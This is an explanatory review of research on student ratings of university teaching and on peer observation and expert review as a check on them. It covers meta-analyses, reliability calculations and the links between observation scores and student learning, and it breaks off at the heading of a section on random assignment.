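# Peer Observation and Expert Review of Teaching as a Check on Student Ratings

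## What are student ratings, and why check them against expert judgement?

Student ratings are the scores students give a course or its teacher on a questionnaire, usually near the end of term. Universities rely on them more than anything else to judge teaching. Many now add a second opinion from people with professional experience of teaching: a colleague who sits in on a class, a committee that reads a file of course materials, or a reviewer from outside the institution. The argument for adding one is based largely on a long dispute over what the ratings measure.

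### From questionnaire to promotion file

A few North American universities were using student rating questionnaires in the 1920s. The practice spread in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and nearly all North American universities use them today. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, describe the usual procedure. In the last weeks of a course, before final grades come out, students fill in a form with statements about qualities such as the teacher's clarity, organisation, enthusiasm and fairness, often on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Many forms also ask for one overall rating of the instructor or the course. The university averages the responses for each item, and often across all items, and compares the result with the mean for the department or the whole university. A lecturer who scores 3.9 in a department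 that averages 4.2 is below average. Godbout-Kinney and Watson, in *Institutional Approaches to Evaluate Teaching Effectiveness*, note that these figures come with little or no interpretation.

Universities first designed student rating forms to evaluate courses and programmes, and only later used them in decisions about careers (Constantinou and Wijnen-Meijer, 2022, *Student evaluations of teaching and the development of a comprehensive measure*). Those decisions now include hiring, dismissal, merit pay, promotion and tenure (a permanent post given to North American academics after a probationary period). By the 1980s, many universities would not consider anyone for promotion without systematic evidence from students.

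This is summative review, which informs a decision on pay, tenure or promotion. Formative review is meant to help the teacher improve, and hardly anybody objects to using ratings that way. Cohen, in *Effectiveness of Student-Rating Feedback for Improving College Instruction*, pooled 22 comparisons and found that college instructors who saw their ratings at mid-semester ended the term with ratings .16 of a point higher than those who did not. That is over a third of a standard deviation, but the measure was again students' opinion of the teaching, so the result doesn't show whether students learned more.

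### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between teachers rather than measurement error. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion people draw from it, in this case that one teacher teaches better than another.

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is reliable, because it shows the same figure every time you step on it. It won't show your true weight, but you can still use it to find out whether you weigh more than your brother, because the two kilos cancel out. In *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching*, Marsh (1984) makes the general point that researchers validate an interpretation of a score, never the test itself, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another.

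Errors in ratings therefore distort comparisons between teachers only when they are larger for some teachers than for others. Suppose lenient markers get an extra half point from their students every term. Their averages will be as steady as anyone's, but the ranking will be wrong, and collecting more questionnaires won't correct it.

### Do students learn more from the teachers they rate highly?

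Researchers have mostly tested this with the multisection study. A large course runs in parallel sections, each with its own instructor but the same syllabus and final exam. Students rate their instructor before they sit the exam. The researcher then correlates the sections' average ratings with their average exam scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together along a straight line, and 0 that they have no linear relation. Students are rarely assigned to sections at random, so the more careful studies first adjust for earlier grades or ability.

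Cohen (1981), in *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, pooled data on 68 multisection courses from 41 studies. On average, achievement had a correlation of .43 with the overall rating of the instructor and .47 with the overall rating of the course. Instructor ratings and achievement therefore shared about 18 percent of their variation (.43 squared). Cohen concluded that students do "a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers", and for three decades reviews and handbooks for new lecturers repeated his conclusion.

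Uttl and colleagues went back to Cohen's data, partly through the doctoral dissertation behind the article, and traced the problem to small studies. Cohen had given every study equal weight, whether it covered five sections or 75, and more than a third covered ten or fewer. A correlation must reach about .88 to be statistically significant with five sections, but only .36 with thirty. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will show large correlations even where the true correlation is tiny. The published studies fit this pattern. One study of eight calculus sections reported a correlation of .91, and a much later one of 190 microeconomics sections reported .04. When Uttl and colleagues counted only the studies with 30 or more sections, Cohen's correlation of .43 fell to .27.

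Their own search found 97 multisection studies, all from colleges and universities. The weighted average correlation was .23. Correcting for small-study bias lowered it to .12, and in the 34 studies that allowed for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected figure was −.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The phrase "are not related" in their subtitle slightly overstates these results. The .12 has a confidence interval of .03 to .21, which excludes zero, and the correction depends heavily on the three largest studies, which all come from one article on economics courses. The relation seems to be weak and possibly nil, and Cohen's figure seems to have been much too high.

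A final exam may be a poor measure of teaching, since an instructor can coach for it. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, found a way round this at the US Air Force Academy, an undergraduate institution that trains officers. Its registrar places students at random into sections of the compulsory core courses, so strong students cannot seek out particular professors. In introductory calculus, all sections share a syllabus and an exam. The professors split the marking by question rather than by section, and they set no quizzes of their own that they could mark generously. All students, including future humanities majors, must then take further mathematics and engineering courses that build on calculus.

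Carrell and West used records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007 to compute two value-added scores for each calculus professor. A value-added score estimates a teacher's effect on students' test results after allowing for their earlier results. One score was based on students' performance in calculus, and the other on their performance in later courses.

When Carrell and West ranked the professors, student ratings correlated positively with value added in the current course (.36) and negatively with value added in later courses (−.31). The professor who ranked last on later results was sixth in the ratings and seventh on current results. Students of lecturers, who were typically younger officers with master's degrees, did better in calculus, while students of associate and full professors did better in later courses. Carrell and West suspect that less experienced professors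 teach closely to the exam, which all the professors see in advance, and that senior ones cover a wider range of material, but they call this speculation.

The effects in the study are small. A professor one standard deviation above the mean raises students' results by about 5 percent of a standard deviation. The conflict between current and later results is also less certain than the rank correlation of −.68 suggests, because the covariance in the underlying model implies a correlation nearer −.15 and does not differ significantly from zero. The study also covers only one course at one military academy. Still, students were randomly assigned, so the results can't be explained by good students choosing good teachers, and high ratings did not identify the professors whose students were best prepared for later work.

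### What might push ratings off course

Grades are often suspected of biasing student ratings. Feldman (2007), in *Identifying Exemplary Teachers and Teaching*, puts the correlation between students' grades and their ratings between .10 and .30, and gives three explanations that probably all hold in part. Students who learn more earn better grades and rightly think better of the teacher. Interest in the subject may raise both grades and ratings. Students may also reward lenient markers with higher ratings. Only the last is bias in Feldman's sense, an influence on the rating that does not reflect the instruction students received.

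*Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning* (Gilbert and Gilbert, 2025) helps to separate these explanations by including an exam that the teachers did not set. The study compared ratings of 160 courses at a veterinary school with students' grades and with their scores on an external exam in the same subjects. Ratings correlated at .35 with the median grade and −.18 with the external score. Because the study compared different subjects rather than sections of one course, differences between subjects could account for some of the negative correlation. But if courses with higher grades had earned their ratings by teaching students more, external scores should have risen with ratings, and they fell slightly instead.

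Students' own accounts give some idea of how this could happen. *Student perceptions of evaluation in undergraduate medical education* reports on focus groups at one medical school. The students knew quite well what a course evaluation should cover, but in practice many based theirs on gut feeling and single events that stood out, good or bad.

The reviews disagree about whether ratings differ by the teacher's gender. Feldman looked at about three dozen studies and found a negligible average correlation of .02 in favour of women. Godbout-Kinney and Watson report that men tend to score higher, and that women and minority academics lose promotions because of lower ratings. They say they left out research that supports the ratings, so their review presents only the case against them.

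### The defence

Marsh's 1984 overview is still a good guide to the case for student ratings. It describes class-average ratings as reliable, stable, dependent more on the teacher than on the course, and relatively valid against a variety of indicators of good teaching. Its main argument is that teaching has several sides, so a teacher may be well organised but dull. Marsh's questionnaire separates nine of these sides, including enthusiasm, organisation, rapport with individual students and fairness of grading. To test whether students distinguish them, Marsh applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which items move together, to ratings from nearly 5,000 classes. The same nine groups of items appeared in one discipline after another, and again when instructors rated their own teaching in 329 courses. Marsh argues that if teaching has several sides, no single criterion, including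 a final exam, can prove or refute the ratings.

Defenders of student ratings also point out that only students see the whole course. A colleague who visits twice sees two hours out of perhaps forty, and doesn't see how the teacher marks essays or treats a student who is falling behind.

These are good arguments for asking students, but weaker ones for what universities commonly do with the answers. Marsh defends a profile of nine scores and objects to the single average, which may summarise an "ill-defined hodgepodge of items". *Evaluating the validity of the student perspectives of teaching survey* (2025) also warns against a single aggregated score. Buchanan, Miranda and Stephens found in 2025 that ratings are less stable than universities tend to assume, according to *When are student evaluations of teaching actually reliable?*, a blog post from Student Voice AI, a company that sells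 survey analysis.

The newest pooled estimate is higher than Uttl's. Şahin Kürşad, İlgün Dibek and Erdoğan (2026), in *A multilevel meta-analysis of student evaluations of teaching and academic achievement*, combined 241 correlations from 57 studies and found an overall correlation of .30, which they call modest. Their main refinement is a model that allows for several correlations coming from one study, which is a separate problem from small studies and selective publication. Uttl and colleagues also found .30, before any correction, in studies that did not allow for students' prior ability, so the new figure does not settle the dispute. Even at face value, a correlation of .30 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in achievement, which makes ratings a weak basis for deciding who keeps a job.

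### Three kinds of expert check

Universities that want a second opinion have three main ways of getting one.

| Check | Who judges | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Peer observation | A colleague, from the same department or another | One or more classes, sometimes with the syllabus and other materials |
| Teaching portfolio | Usually a promotion or tenure committee | A file that the teacher puts together: syllabuses, assignments, student work, reflections |
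| External review | People from outside the institution, such as inspectors or a national panel | Classes, documents or statistics, depending on the scheme |

The advantage in each case is that the judge knows things students do not. A chemist, for example, can tell whether a chemistry course is out of date. The drawback is that the judge sees only a little of the teaching, and in a portfolio the teacher has chosen all of what the judge sees.

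Any of the three can serve either purpose. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) recommends a typical formative observation in its 2025 report on teaching. The teacher invites a colleague, somebody from another department or a member of the university's teaching centre, meets them beforehand to agree what to watch for, and discusses the observation with them afterwards. In a summative review, the observer writes a report for decision-makers.

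Godbout-Kinney and Watson compared the rules for summative review at four universities and found that practice varies a good deal. The University of British Columbia trains its reviewers, sends at least two, and reviews tenured staff at least once every five years. The University of Toronto sends one observer, without training, for at least two observations per report. The University of New South Wales requires a review for every promotion and teaching award. Texas A&M uses two reviewers but has no formal structure for the process. All four still collect student ratings, so the expert's report supplements the students' scores.

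Expert review can correct student ratings only if it catches errors in them. Suppose students and a colleague each score a teacher, with errors of the same typical size. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the two scores halves the error variance. If the errors have a correlation of .5, averaging removes only a quarter of the variance, and if they are identical, it removes none. Mistakes that two kinds of judge make for the same reason are called shared error. Because errors can be shared, close agreement between experts and students is weak evidence that either is right.

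The rules of a review can also make it a weaker check. Toronto's guidance strongly suggests that negative judgement has no place in the process, so an observer who follows it will find it hard to contradict an undeserved high rating. Reviewers have also made the same mistake as students. In *Evidence in Education*, Inglis describes narrated on-screen mathematical proofs that impressed students, peer observers and the expert reviewers of a grant application, although undergraduates retained less from them than from a textbook version.

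## How many observers and visits make a dependable score?

Suppose a chemist sits in on a colleague's lecture and gives it 3 out of 5. The score partly reflects how well the colleague teaches, but it also depends on the observer, the day and the questions on the form. The chemist may be a strict marker. The lecture may have been on laboratory safety, which is hard to make interesting. The form may include a question about class discussion when the lecture was a derivation, which leaves little to discuss. Researchers call these sources of error the rater, the lesson and the item.

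The sources also interact. A rater who is fair to most teachers may be hard on anyone who reads from slides, and a teacher who explains most topics well may struggle with one. Unexplained variation, such as that caused by a rater's lapse of attention, goes into a residual.

Rater bias can account for nearly as much of the variation in ratings as the quality of teaching does. In *Observer ratings of instructional quality*, Praetorius, Lenske and Helmke (2012) had twelve trained raters judge 57 videotaped sequences from school lessons. Depending on the aspect of teaching, instructional quality accounted for 16 to 44 percent of the variance in ratings, and rater bias for 12 to 40 percent. They also had 390 teachers and student teachers with no rater training judge three of the sequences. The trained raters referred more often to the features that matter for good instruction, but their ratings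 were no more reliable.

### Splitting the error by source

A generalizability study splits measurement error by source and predicts how much more raters, lessons or items would reduce it. The analyst treats every score as a sum:

score = overall average + teacher + rater + lesson + item + interactions + residual

A statistical model then estimates how much each term varies. Only the variation between teachers counts as signal. Averaging shrinks the rest, so a teacher's mean over four lessons carries a quarter of the lesson variance that a single lesson does. Reliability follows from what is left:

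reliability = teacher variance / (teacher variance + error variance)

Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero (2026), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings*, provide data for a worked example. They studied 100 teachers at Enseñá por Argentina, a non-profit that places graduates in hard-to-staff schools. In the 2014 school year, a coach watched each teacher twice and scored six areas of teaching from 1 to 5. The variance between teachers was .113. Teachers also varied from one visit to the next (.082) and from one area to another (.034), and the residual was .229. A teacher's final score averages two visits and six areas, or twelve scores in all, so its error variance is

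.082/2 + .034/6 + .229/12 = .066

and its reliability is .113/(.113 + .066), or .63.

The same calculation gives estimates for other plans. One visit gives .47, three give .71 and four give .76, so each extra visit adds less than the one before. Scoring twelve areas instead of six, still with two visits, would raise the figure only to .68, so a third visit would help more here than a longer form.

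A generalizability study can separate the effects of only those factors that its design varies. Each coach visited alone, so nobody knows how a second coach would have scored the same lesson.

### Why agreement about a lesson is not enough

Schools and universities that check their observers usually test whether two of them give the same lesson the same score, often aiming for 80 percent agreement. In *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012) examined how far that level of agreement shows that a score is dependable. Nine trained raters each scored the same 24 videotaped lessons, three from each of eight middle-school mathematics teachers. They rated every seven-and-a-half-minute segment as low, medium or high on a list of items.

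Raters agreed most on two items, major mathematical errors (85 percent) and developing general rules from examples (83 percent). Yet differences between teachers accounted for only 13 percent of the variance on the first and none on the second. Hill and colleagues think the raters agreed because these things seldom happened. If almost no segment contains a major error, two raters who keep marking "low" will nearly always agree but learn very little about which teacher is better.

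Raters can also agree closely on something that changes from lesson to lesson. They agreed 69 percent of the time on whether a teacher used diagrams or other representations of a mathematical idea, but only 1 percent of the variance was between teachers, compared with 20 percent between lessons by the same teacher. Two observers might describe one lesson accurately and still misjudge the teacher, who may rarely use diagrams in other lessons. Raters agreed less often on the item about mathematical language, 55 percent of the time, but 42 percent of its variance was between teachers. Hill and colleagues kept that item and dropped the one on representations.

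The items fall into three groups: the richness of the mathematics, the teacher's errors and imprecision, and the students' part in the reasoning. The researchers calculated how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of lessons and raters.

| Lessons | Raters per lesson | Richness | Errors | Student reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .45 | .37 | .46 |
| 1 | 4 | .67 | .61 | .68 |
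| 2 | 2 | .71 | .64 | .74 |
| 4 | 1 | .69 | .63 | .77 |
| 4 | 4 | .86 | .83 | .90 |

The middle three rows all use four scorings per teacher. Using all four on one lesson is the worst plan for every group of items, but the margin is wide only for student reasoning. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only eight teachers. Hill and colleagues also picked teachers who differed in their mathematical knowledge, which probably makes the scores seem to distinguish teachers better than they would in an ordinary school.

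The figures in the table are for ranking teachers when the same raters score everyone, so a strict rater lowers every score alike and leaves the order unchanged. Strictness matters when a committee compares a teacher with a fixed standard, as it might for tenure. With three lessons and two raters, reliability for student reasoning was .81 for ranking but .60 for judging against a standard, because raters differed greatly in how strictly they scored it. For richness, where they differed less, reliability dropped from .77 to .73.

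Differences in how strictly observers score are often a problem for university departments, even when they only want a ranking. If a different colleague visits each lecturer, a lecturer's place depends partly on how strict that colleague is. Hill and colleagues make the same point about school principals, who score only their own staff, so a score of 3 in one school may not mean the same as a 3 in another.

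### One visit to a school lesson

Ganimian and colleagues collected 44 estimates of the reliability of one classroom observation by one rater. All come from generalizability studies in schools and pre-schools in rich countries, mostly the United States. The mean was .39 and the median .38, and only three reached .70. On average, about three-fifths of the variation in single-visit scores did not reflect lasting differences between teachers.

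Researchers ran these studies and usually trained and tested their raters, which favoured dependable scores. But many of the raters worked from video, which may have made scores less dependable. One of the listed studies, of secondary schools, used the same instrument for live visits and recordings. Its reliabilities ranged from .38 to .61 for live visits and from .25 to .44 for recordings.

The coaches and fellow trainees who observed teachers in Argentina had a one-hour training session. The reliability of their single observations also averaged .39, which suggests that ordinary practitioners can do about as well as researchers' raters. But scores from two lessons ranged in reliability from 0, which is pure noise, to .75. In the worst case, a teacher who averaged 3 over two lessons could have had a long-run score between 2.33 and 3.67, a range that covers about a third of the scale.

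The .75 may be too high. It comes from two weeks of practice teaching before the school year, when the same fellow trainee watched both of a teacher's lessons. Each coach observed several teachers, but each trainee observed only one. A lenient trainee therefore raised both of one teacher's scores and nobody else's, and the analysis counts that leniency as a real difference between teachers, which raises the reliability. When a different trainee watched each lesson, reliability was .51 in 2015 and 0 in 2014.

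Ganimian and colleagues advise caution about the comparison because the organisation did not assign observers at random and these groups had 20 to 43 teachers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if part of the .75 came from observers scoring in the same habitual way each time. A university that sends the same colleague twice will also get two similar scores, which may make them seem more dependable than they are.

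### A second observer or a second visit?

Ho and Kane (2013), in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, studied this question in Hillsborough County, Florida. In their study, 129 observers (53 school administrators and 76 teachers working full-time as peer observers) scored videos of 67 teachers who had volunteered. Each observer gave 24 scores on the district's usual four-point form.

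The MET project's brief *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) reports a reliability of .51 when the teacher's own administrator scores one full lesson. Reliability rises to .58 if the same administrator scores a second lesson, and to .67 if another administrator from the same school scores the second lesson instead.

The error can be roughly divided by source. If the variance of a single score is 1, then .51 reflects the teacher and .49 is error. If the error were independent on each occasion, averaging two scores would halve it, and reliability would be .51/(.51 + .245), or about .68. Adding a second observer raises reliability to almost exactly that level. A second visit by the same observer raises it only to .58, which implies that about half of the original error is specific to the observer and recurs on each visit. On these figures, one administrator could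 watch a teacher every week for a year and still not get much beyond .67, which two administrators reach with one lesson each.

Ho and Kane found a likely reason for some of this. When observers formed a good or bad impression of a teacher in the first several videos, it tended to affect their later scores.

Shorter visits can free up time for extra observers. Scores from the first 15 minutes of a lesson were about 60 percent as reliable as scores from a whole lesson and took a third of the time. Combining one full observation by an administrator with 15-minute observations by three different peers also gave a reliability of .67. But part of a lesson isn't always enough. Some kinds of teaching on the Hillsborough form seldom appeared in the first 15 minutes. In the study by Hill and colleagues, stopping after 30 minutes made little difference to the scores for errors, but it cut the reliability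 of one rater's score for student reasoning from .46 to .32.

The Hillsborough study was part of the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, a three-year research programme in American school districts funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. An earlier and much larger MET study of more than 1,300 teachers was less encouraging. Kane and Staiger reported that it took four lessons, each scored by a different rater, to reach a reliability of about .65. The reliability of a single observation ranged from .14 to .37 across the five observation instruments they compared.

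Two administrators in Hillsborough scored as reliably as four of these raters, partly because they saw bigger differences between their teachers than outsiders did, and bigger differences raise reliability. They also knew the teachers already, and two administrators in the same building may have heard the same stories about them. Agreement based on shared stories would raise reliability without making the scores more accurate. Such agreement can't be the whole explanation, because the administrators ranked their teachers much as outside observers did.

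### Visits to university classes

Centra (1974), in *Colleagues as Raters of Classroom Instruction*, tried to remove the influence of reputation by studying a small, new university, where academics had had little time to hear how their colleagues taught. Of the 78 teachers with ratings, 54 had a full set of two visits from each of three colleagues. The average correlation between two colleagues' scores for the same teachers was only .26. The colleagues also rated generously, which left little room for scores to separate good teachers from very good ones.

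The study is half a century old and covers one institution, but it is unusual in having several academics visit the same university teachers. Most other precise figures come from schools. The study's result fits the school research reasonably well, since many of the estimates that Ganimian and colleagues collected are .26 or lower.

Even when observers mostly agree, a dependable score can take a great many visits. Weston, Hayward and Laursen found this in *When Seeing is Believing*. They observed 177 classes in undergraduate mathematics courses at three public American universities. Every two minutes, the observers noted which activities were going on, such as lecturing, group work or a student asking a question, rather than judging quality. Observers can agree on this much more easily than on whether an explanation was clear, and in a preliminary test one trained observer reached a reliability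 of .84.

However, when Weston and colleagues asked how well a sample of classes represented the whole semester, they found that one observer would have to attend eleven classes to reach .80, and that nine classes gave .77. So many visits were needed because teachers did different things on different days. Suppose the share of class time a teacher spends lecturing has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points from one class to the next. An observer who sees three classes and records 50 percent lecturing can say only that the figure for the semester is probably between 33 and 67 percent. In Weston and colleagues' data, the standard deviation for lecturing was larger, at 22 points.

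The eleven-visit figure is for describing how someone teaches a course, so a committee can't use it to decide how many visits it needs to rank teachers. Weston and colleagues counted differences between activities as true variation, such as lecturing being more common than student questions. Differences in teachers' overall averages made up just 0.1 percent of the variance. Ranking teachers by quality would be a separate exercise, and it would bring back the disagreements between raters that the two-minute checklist avoids.

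Other studies give different numbers. In Weston and colleagues' comparison, one observer needed ten visits to reach .90 with Dutch primary and secondary teachers, but only four with high-school history teachers, whose lessons varied very little. The number of visits needed depends on the form, the observers, the subject and how much the teachers differ.

Current university minimums still look too low by any of these standards. The University of Toronto requires at least two observations by one person, an arrangement that reached a reliability of only .58 in Hillsborough with trained observers. The University of British Columbia requires at least two reviewers, which is a better design, but if they agreed no more than the colleagues in Centra's study did, their score would have a reliability of about .41.

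A dependable score matters much less when the visit is formative, because the teacher can tell the observer that the class was unusual and nobody compares the result with anyone else's. As a compromise for summative review, Hill and colleagues suggest observing most teachers a few times and reserving the long series of visits for novices and those whose first scores cause concern.

### Three colleagues against 25 students

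Students, too, are untrained and disagree with one another. Marsh's 1984 overview puts the reliability of one student's rating at .23, slightly lower than the .26 for one colleague's rating in Centra's study. The main advantage of student ratings is that there are many of them.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much this is worth. Let r be the reliability of one rater's score, which the average correlation between two raters estimates. If the total variance is 1, then r is the part that belongs to the teacher and 1 − r is error. Averaging n raters with unrelated errors divides the error by n, so the reliability R of the average is r/(r + (1 − r)/n). Multiplying top and bottom by n gives the usual form:

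R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For a class of 25 students, R is (25 × .23)/(1 + 24 × .23) = 5.75/6.52, or about .88. For three colleagues, it is .78/1.52, or about .51.

| Number of raters | Students (r = .23) | Colleagues (r = .26) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .26 |
| 3 | .47 | .51 |
| 5 | .60 | .64 |
| 10 | .75 | .78 |
| 21 | .86 | .88 |
| 25 | .88 | .90 |

It would take about 21 colleagues to match the reliability of the class's average rating. If each visited twice, as the colleagues in Centra's study did, one teacher would need 42 visits. Marsh's own reliability figures for class averages, which are close to the formula's, are .60 for five students, .74 for ten, .90 for 25 and .95 for 50.

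Ratings from three colleagues are about as reliable as ratings from three or four students, so a panel of colleagues can rival student ratings for reliability in a small seminar, or in a large course where hardly anyone fills in the form.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Raters are interchangeable, so the twentieth colleague is as good a judge as the first. A department that had to find 21 observers might well run out of willing and competent ones.
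- Their errors are unrelated. The Hillsborough figures show how far the formula can mislead when this is false: it would predict .68 for two scores from the same administrator, who in fact reached .58.
- The two values of r describe the teachers in question. Reliability depends on how much teachers differ, so both values would fall in a department where everyone teaches about equally well.
- The values are accurate. The .26 comes from 54 teachers at one university. If it were really .20, matching the class would take 30 colleagues, and if it were .35, it would take 14. With the school average of .39 for a single observation, it would take 12.

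Student ratings can also have a reliability well below .88. In the Argentine schools, a single student's response had a reliability of .03 to .25, and averages over about 20 to 25 students ranged from .33 to .85. Even with the lowest estimate for colleagues in the list above, the class's ratings are more reliable in a typical university course, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Averaging student and colleague scores equally can produce a less reliable score than using the students' alone. If both groups are trying to measure the same thing and their scores are on a common scale, giving equal weight to the average from 25 students and the average from three colleagues yields a reliability of about .79, compared with .88 for the students alone. The best mixture would give the colleagues about an eighth of the weight, and would raise reliability only to just under .90. A few colleagues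 add almost nothing as extra raters of the same thing, so the reason for asking them has to be that they notice something students do not.

### When a steady average is wrong

A class average with a reliability of .88 can still rank teachers wrongly if some of them mark leniently, because any influence shared by students in one class but not by other classes counts as part of the teaching in that coefficient. A badly planned syllabus or an 8 a.m. class time would have the same effect. On a smaller scale, the scores from the trainees in Argentina also seemed more reliable than they were, because one person's leniency affected both of a teacher's scores.

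Suppose that, of the .23 on which students agree, .15 reflects teaching and .08 reflects lenient marking. Averaging the ratings of 25 students shrinks the remaining .77 to .03. The variance of the average is then .15 + .08 + .03, or .26, and teaching accounts for about 58 percent of it, even though the reliability is .88. With 100 students, reliability rises to .97, but the share for teaching reaches only 63 percent and can never exceed .15/.23, or 65 percent.

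If half of the .23 reflected teaching and half reflected leniency, teaching would account for only 44 percent of the variance in the class average. Three colleagues with a reliability of .51 would then be the better judges, provided their agreement reflected the teaching and not something else, such as a shared liking for the lecturer. Outside evidence, such as what the students go on to learn, is needed to determine how much of the agreement within either group concerns the teaching, because even strong agreement could have another source.

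## Do observers' scores track what students learn?

To test observers' scores against learning, researchers need a measure, independent of the observer, of how much each teacher's students learned. This is hard to get because students differ before a course begins, so a class may do well simply because of who is in it.

### Ways of testing a score

Most school studies use value-added scores. Suppose pupils across a school district who scored 60 last year average 64 this year. If one teacher's pupils all scored 60 last year and now average 67, the teacher's value-added score is 3 points. Real models also adjust for factors such as family poverty and classmates' earlier results.

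These models use records that schools already keep, so they can cover thousands of teachers. However, they can adjust only for recorded differences between pupils. If a head gives the most motivated pupils to the same teacher every year, some of their motivation will count as the teacher's effect. A keen class may also impress an observer, which would create a correlation between the two scores even if the observer noticed nothing about the teaching. Comparing observations from one year with test results from another reduces that risk, because the pupils are different.

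University students rarely take a standard test before and after a course, so researchers usually use multisection studies. But students often choose their sections, and few courses have enough instructors to give a precise correlation.

Randomly assigning classes to teachers is the best way to deal with differences between students, but it doesn't show which part of the teaching helped. A teacher who asks searching questions may also know more mathematics, and students may learn more because of that knowledge. A promotion committee doesn't need to separate the two, since it only wants to know who teaches well, but anyone who plans to train teachers to ask more searching questions needs to know whether the questions themselves help.

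Researchers have also tested value-added scores this way. *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality* (Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues, 2017) combined three experiments in American schools and concluded that scores from ordinary years predict, without bias on average, how a teacher's pupils will do after random assignment. Value-added is therefore a fair way to compare groups of teachers within a school, although one teacher's score for one year contains a lot of error.

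### Judges who agreed and were wrong

In one of the earliest studies, *Student Achievement as a Measure of Instructor Effectiveness*, a research report for the US Air Force, Morsh, Burgess and Smith (1955) compared ratings of instructors with their students' achievement. Students' ratings were related to achievement, while those from peers and supervisors were not. A single military study this old can't settle much about universities, but it did compare all three groups' ratings with the same measure of achievement.

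In *Do We Know a Successful Teacher When We See One?*, Strong, Gargani and Hacifazlioğlu (2011) showed judges short video clips of mathematics lessons in American primary schools and asked them which teachers were good at raising test results. The researchers already knew the answer from the teachers' value-added scores.

The first experiment used clips of seven teachers from a California district, and the second and third used clips of eight teachers from Tennessee. In each of the previous three years, four of the Tennessee teachers had been at least half a standard deviation above their district's average and the other four at least half a standard deviation below it, so the judges did not have to make fine distinctions.

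In the first two experiments, the judges had no training and no scoring form, and their accuracy was below 50 percent. In the third, trained observers used the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), an established observation form, and still did no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. People with long experience of observing lessons did as badly as the other adults. Primary-school children took part only in the first experiment. They were not very accurate either, but they did better than any group of adults.

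The judges nevertheless agreed closely with one another, so they clearly shared the same error. They seem to have relied heavily on whether the pupils looked engaged, according to a teacher educator's summary of Strong and colleagues, but pupils can look engaged without learning much.

The weakness of these experiments is that they used only fifteen teachers, each judged from a short clip of one lesson. If two of the good teachers happened to look dull in their clips, nearly every judge would have misjudged them, and adding more judges would not have corrected the error. The results are good evidence against trusting a quick impression, but weaker evidence about how well the same judges could do after watching several whole lessons.

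### Small correlations in large studies

Much larger studies have found that observation scores do rise with learning, but only slightly. In a report for the US Department of Education, Gill, Shoji, Coen and Place (2016) used data from the MET project to compare five widely used observation forms, with figures for seven dimensions of teaching. The table gives the correlation between scores on each dimension and teachers' underlying value-added, adjusted for measurement error. The last column gives the share of correlations for individual forms, subjects and age groups that were statistically significant.

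| Dimension of teaching | Adjusted correlation | Separate correlations that were significant |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom management | .28 | 10 of 17 |
| Student intellectual engagement with content | .22 | 4 of 14 |
| Feedback and assessment | .20 | 10 of 17 |
| Supportive learning environment | .18 | 4 of 14 |
| Lesson structure and facilitation | .18 | 6 of 20 |
| Language and discourse | .14 | 4 of 17 |
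| Content understanding | .13 | 4 of 14 |

All seven adjusted correlations differ reliably from zero, but they are small. Inglis compares them with the correlation between height and intelligence, which is about .20. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-scoring of two teachers also has the higher value-added is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For classroom management this gives 59 percent, and for content understanding 54 percent. A committee that ranked teachers on either would do better than a coin toss, but it would still get a great many pairs the wrong way round.

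The unadjusted correlations in the MET project were lower still, partly because unreliable scores weaken any correlation. *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper?* (Gargani and Strong, 2014) reports correlations of .09 to .27 for mathematics and .04 to .11 for English.

MET's raters were trained outsiders who scored videos. Universities generally send a colleague to observe, and the closest large study of observation by colleagues comes from English state secondary schools. For *Characterising Effective Teaching*, Burgess, Rawal and Taylor (2022) had 231 teachers observe 251 others at 32 schools over two years. The observers had little training and the same status as the teachers they watched. They scored ten skills on a 12-point scale using the Framework for Teaching, a form that describes ineffective, basic, effective and highly effective practice. The researchers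 then compared the scores with the results of about 7,000 pupils in GCSEs, the national exams taken in England at about 16.

Pupils whose teacher scored in the top quarter did about .08 of a standard deviation better than similar pupils whose teacher scored in the bottom quarter, or roughly three percentile points for an average pupil. In Cincinnati, where the school system also scores specific teaching practices, the gap between the same two groups was two or three percentile points on state tests, according to a research summary by the Mackinac Center, a Michigan policy institute.

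These differences are tiny compared with the differences between pupils, but so are the effects of everything else about a teacher. Burgess and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation difference in observation scores accounts for perhaps a third of what a teacher contributes to exam results. The relation was weaker for strong pupils. An average pupil gained .06 of a standard deviation with a teacher who scored one standard deviation higher, while a pupil one standard deviation above average gained .03. If that pattern continues into higher education, where most students were among the stronger pupils at school, observation scores may predict even less there.

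The colleagues who observed were somewhat generous, but their scores differed more between teachers than those of trained outsiders in earlier research, perhaps because the scale was longer. They were much less able to separate one skill from another. Scores on any two of the ten skills had an average correlation of .70, so the form mostly recorded a single overall opinion.

The observers also recorded how teachers used class time, without judging it. Pupils did better in mathematics when teachers gave more time to individual practice, and in English when they gave more time to work with classmates. This held among teachers with the same quality scores, so the record of activities contained information about learning that the scores did not.

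Burgess and colleagues compared each teacher only with others scored by the same observer, and allowed for pupils' earlier results, poverty, classmates and school. But nobody assigned pupils to teachers at random, and the researchers could not measure how well the teachers knew their subjects.

### After random assignment

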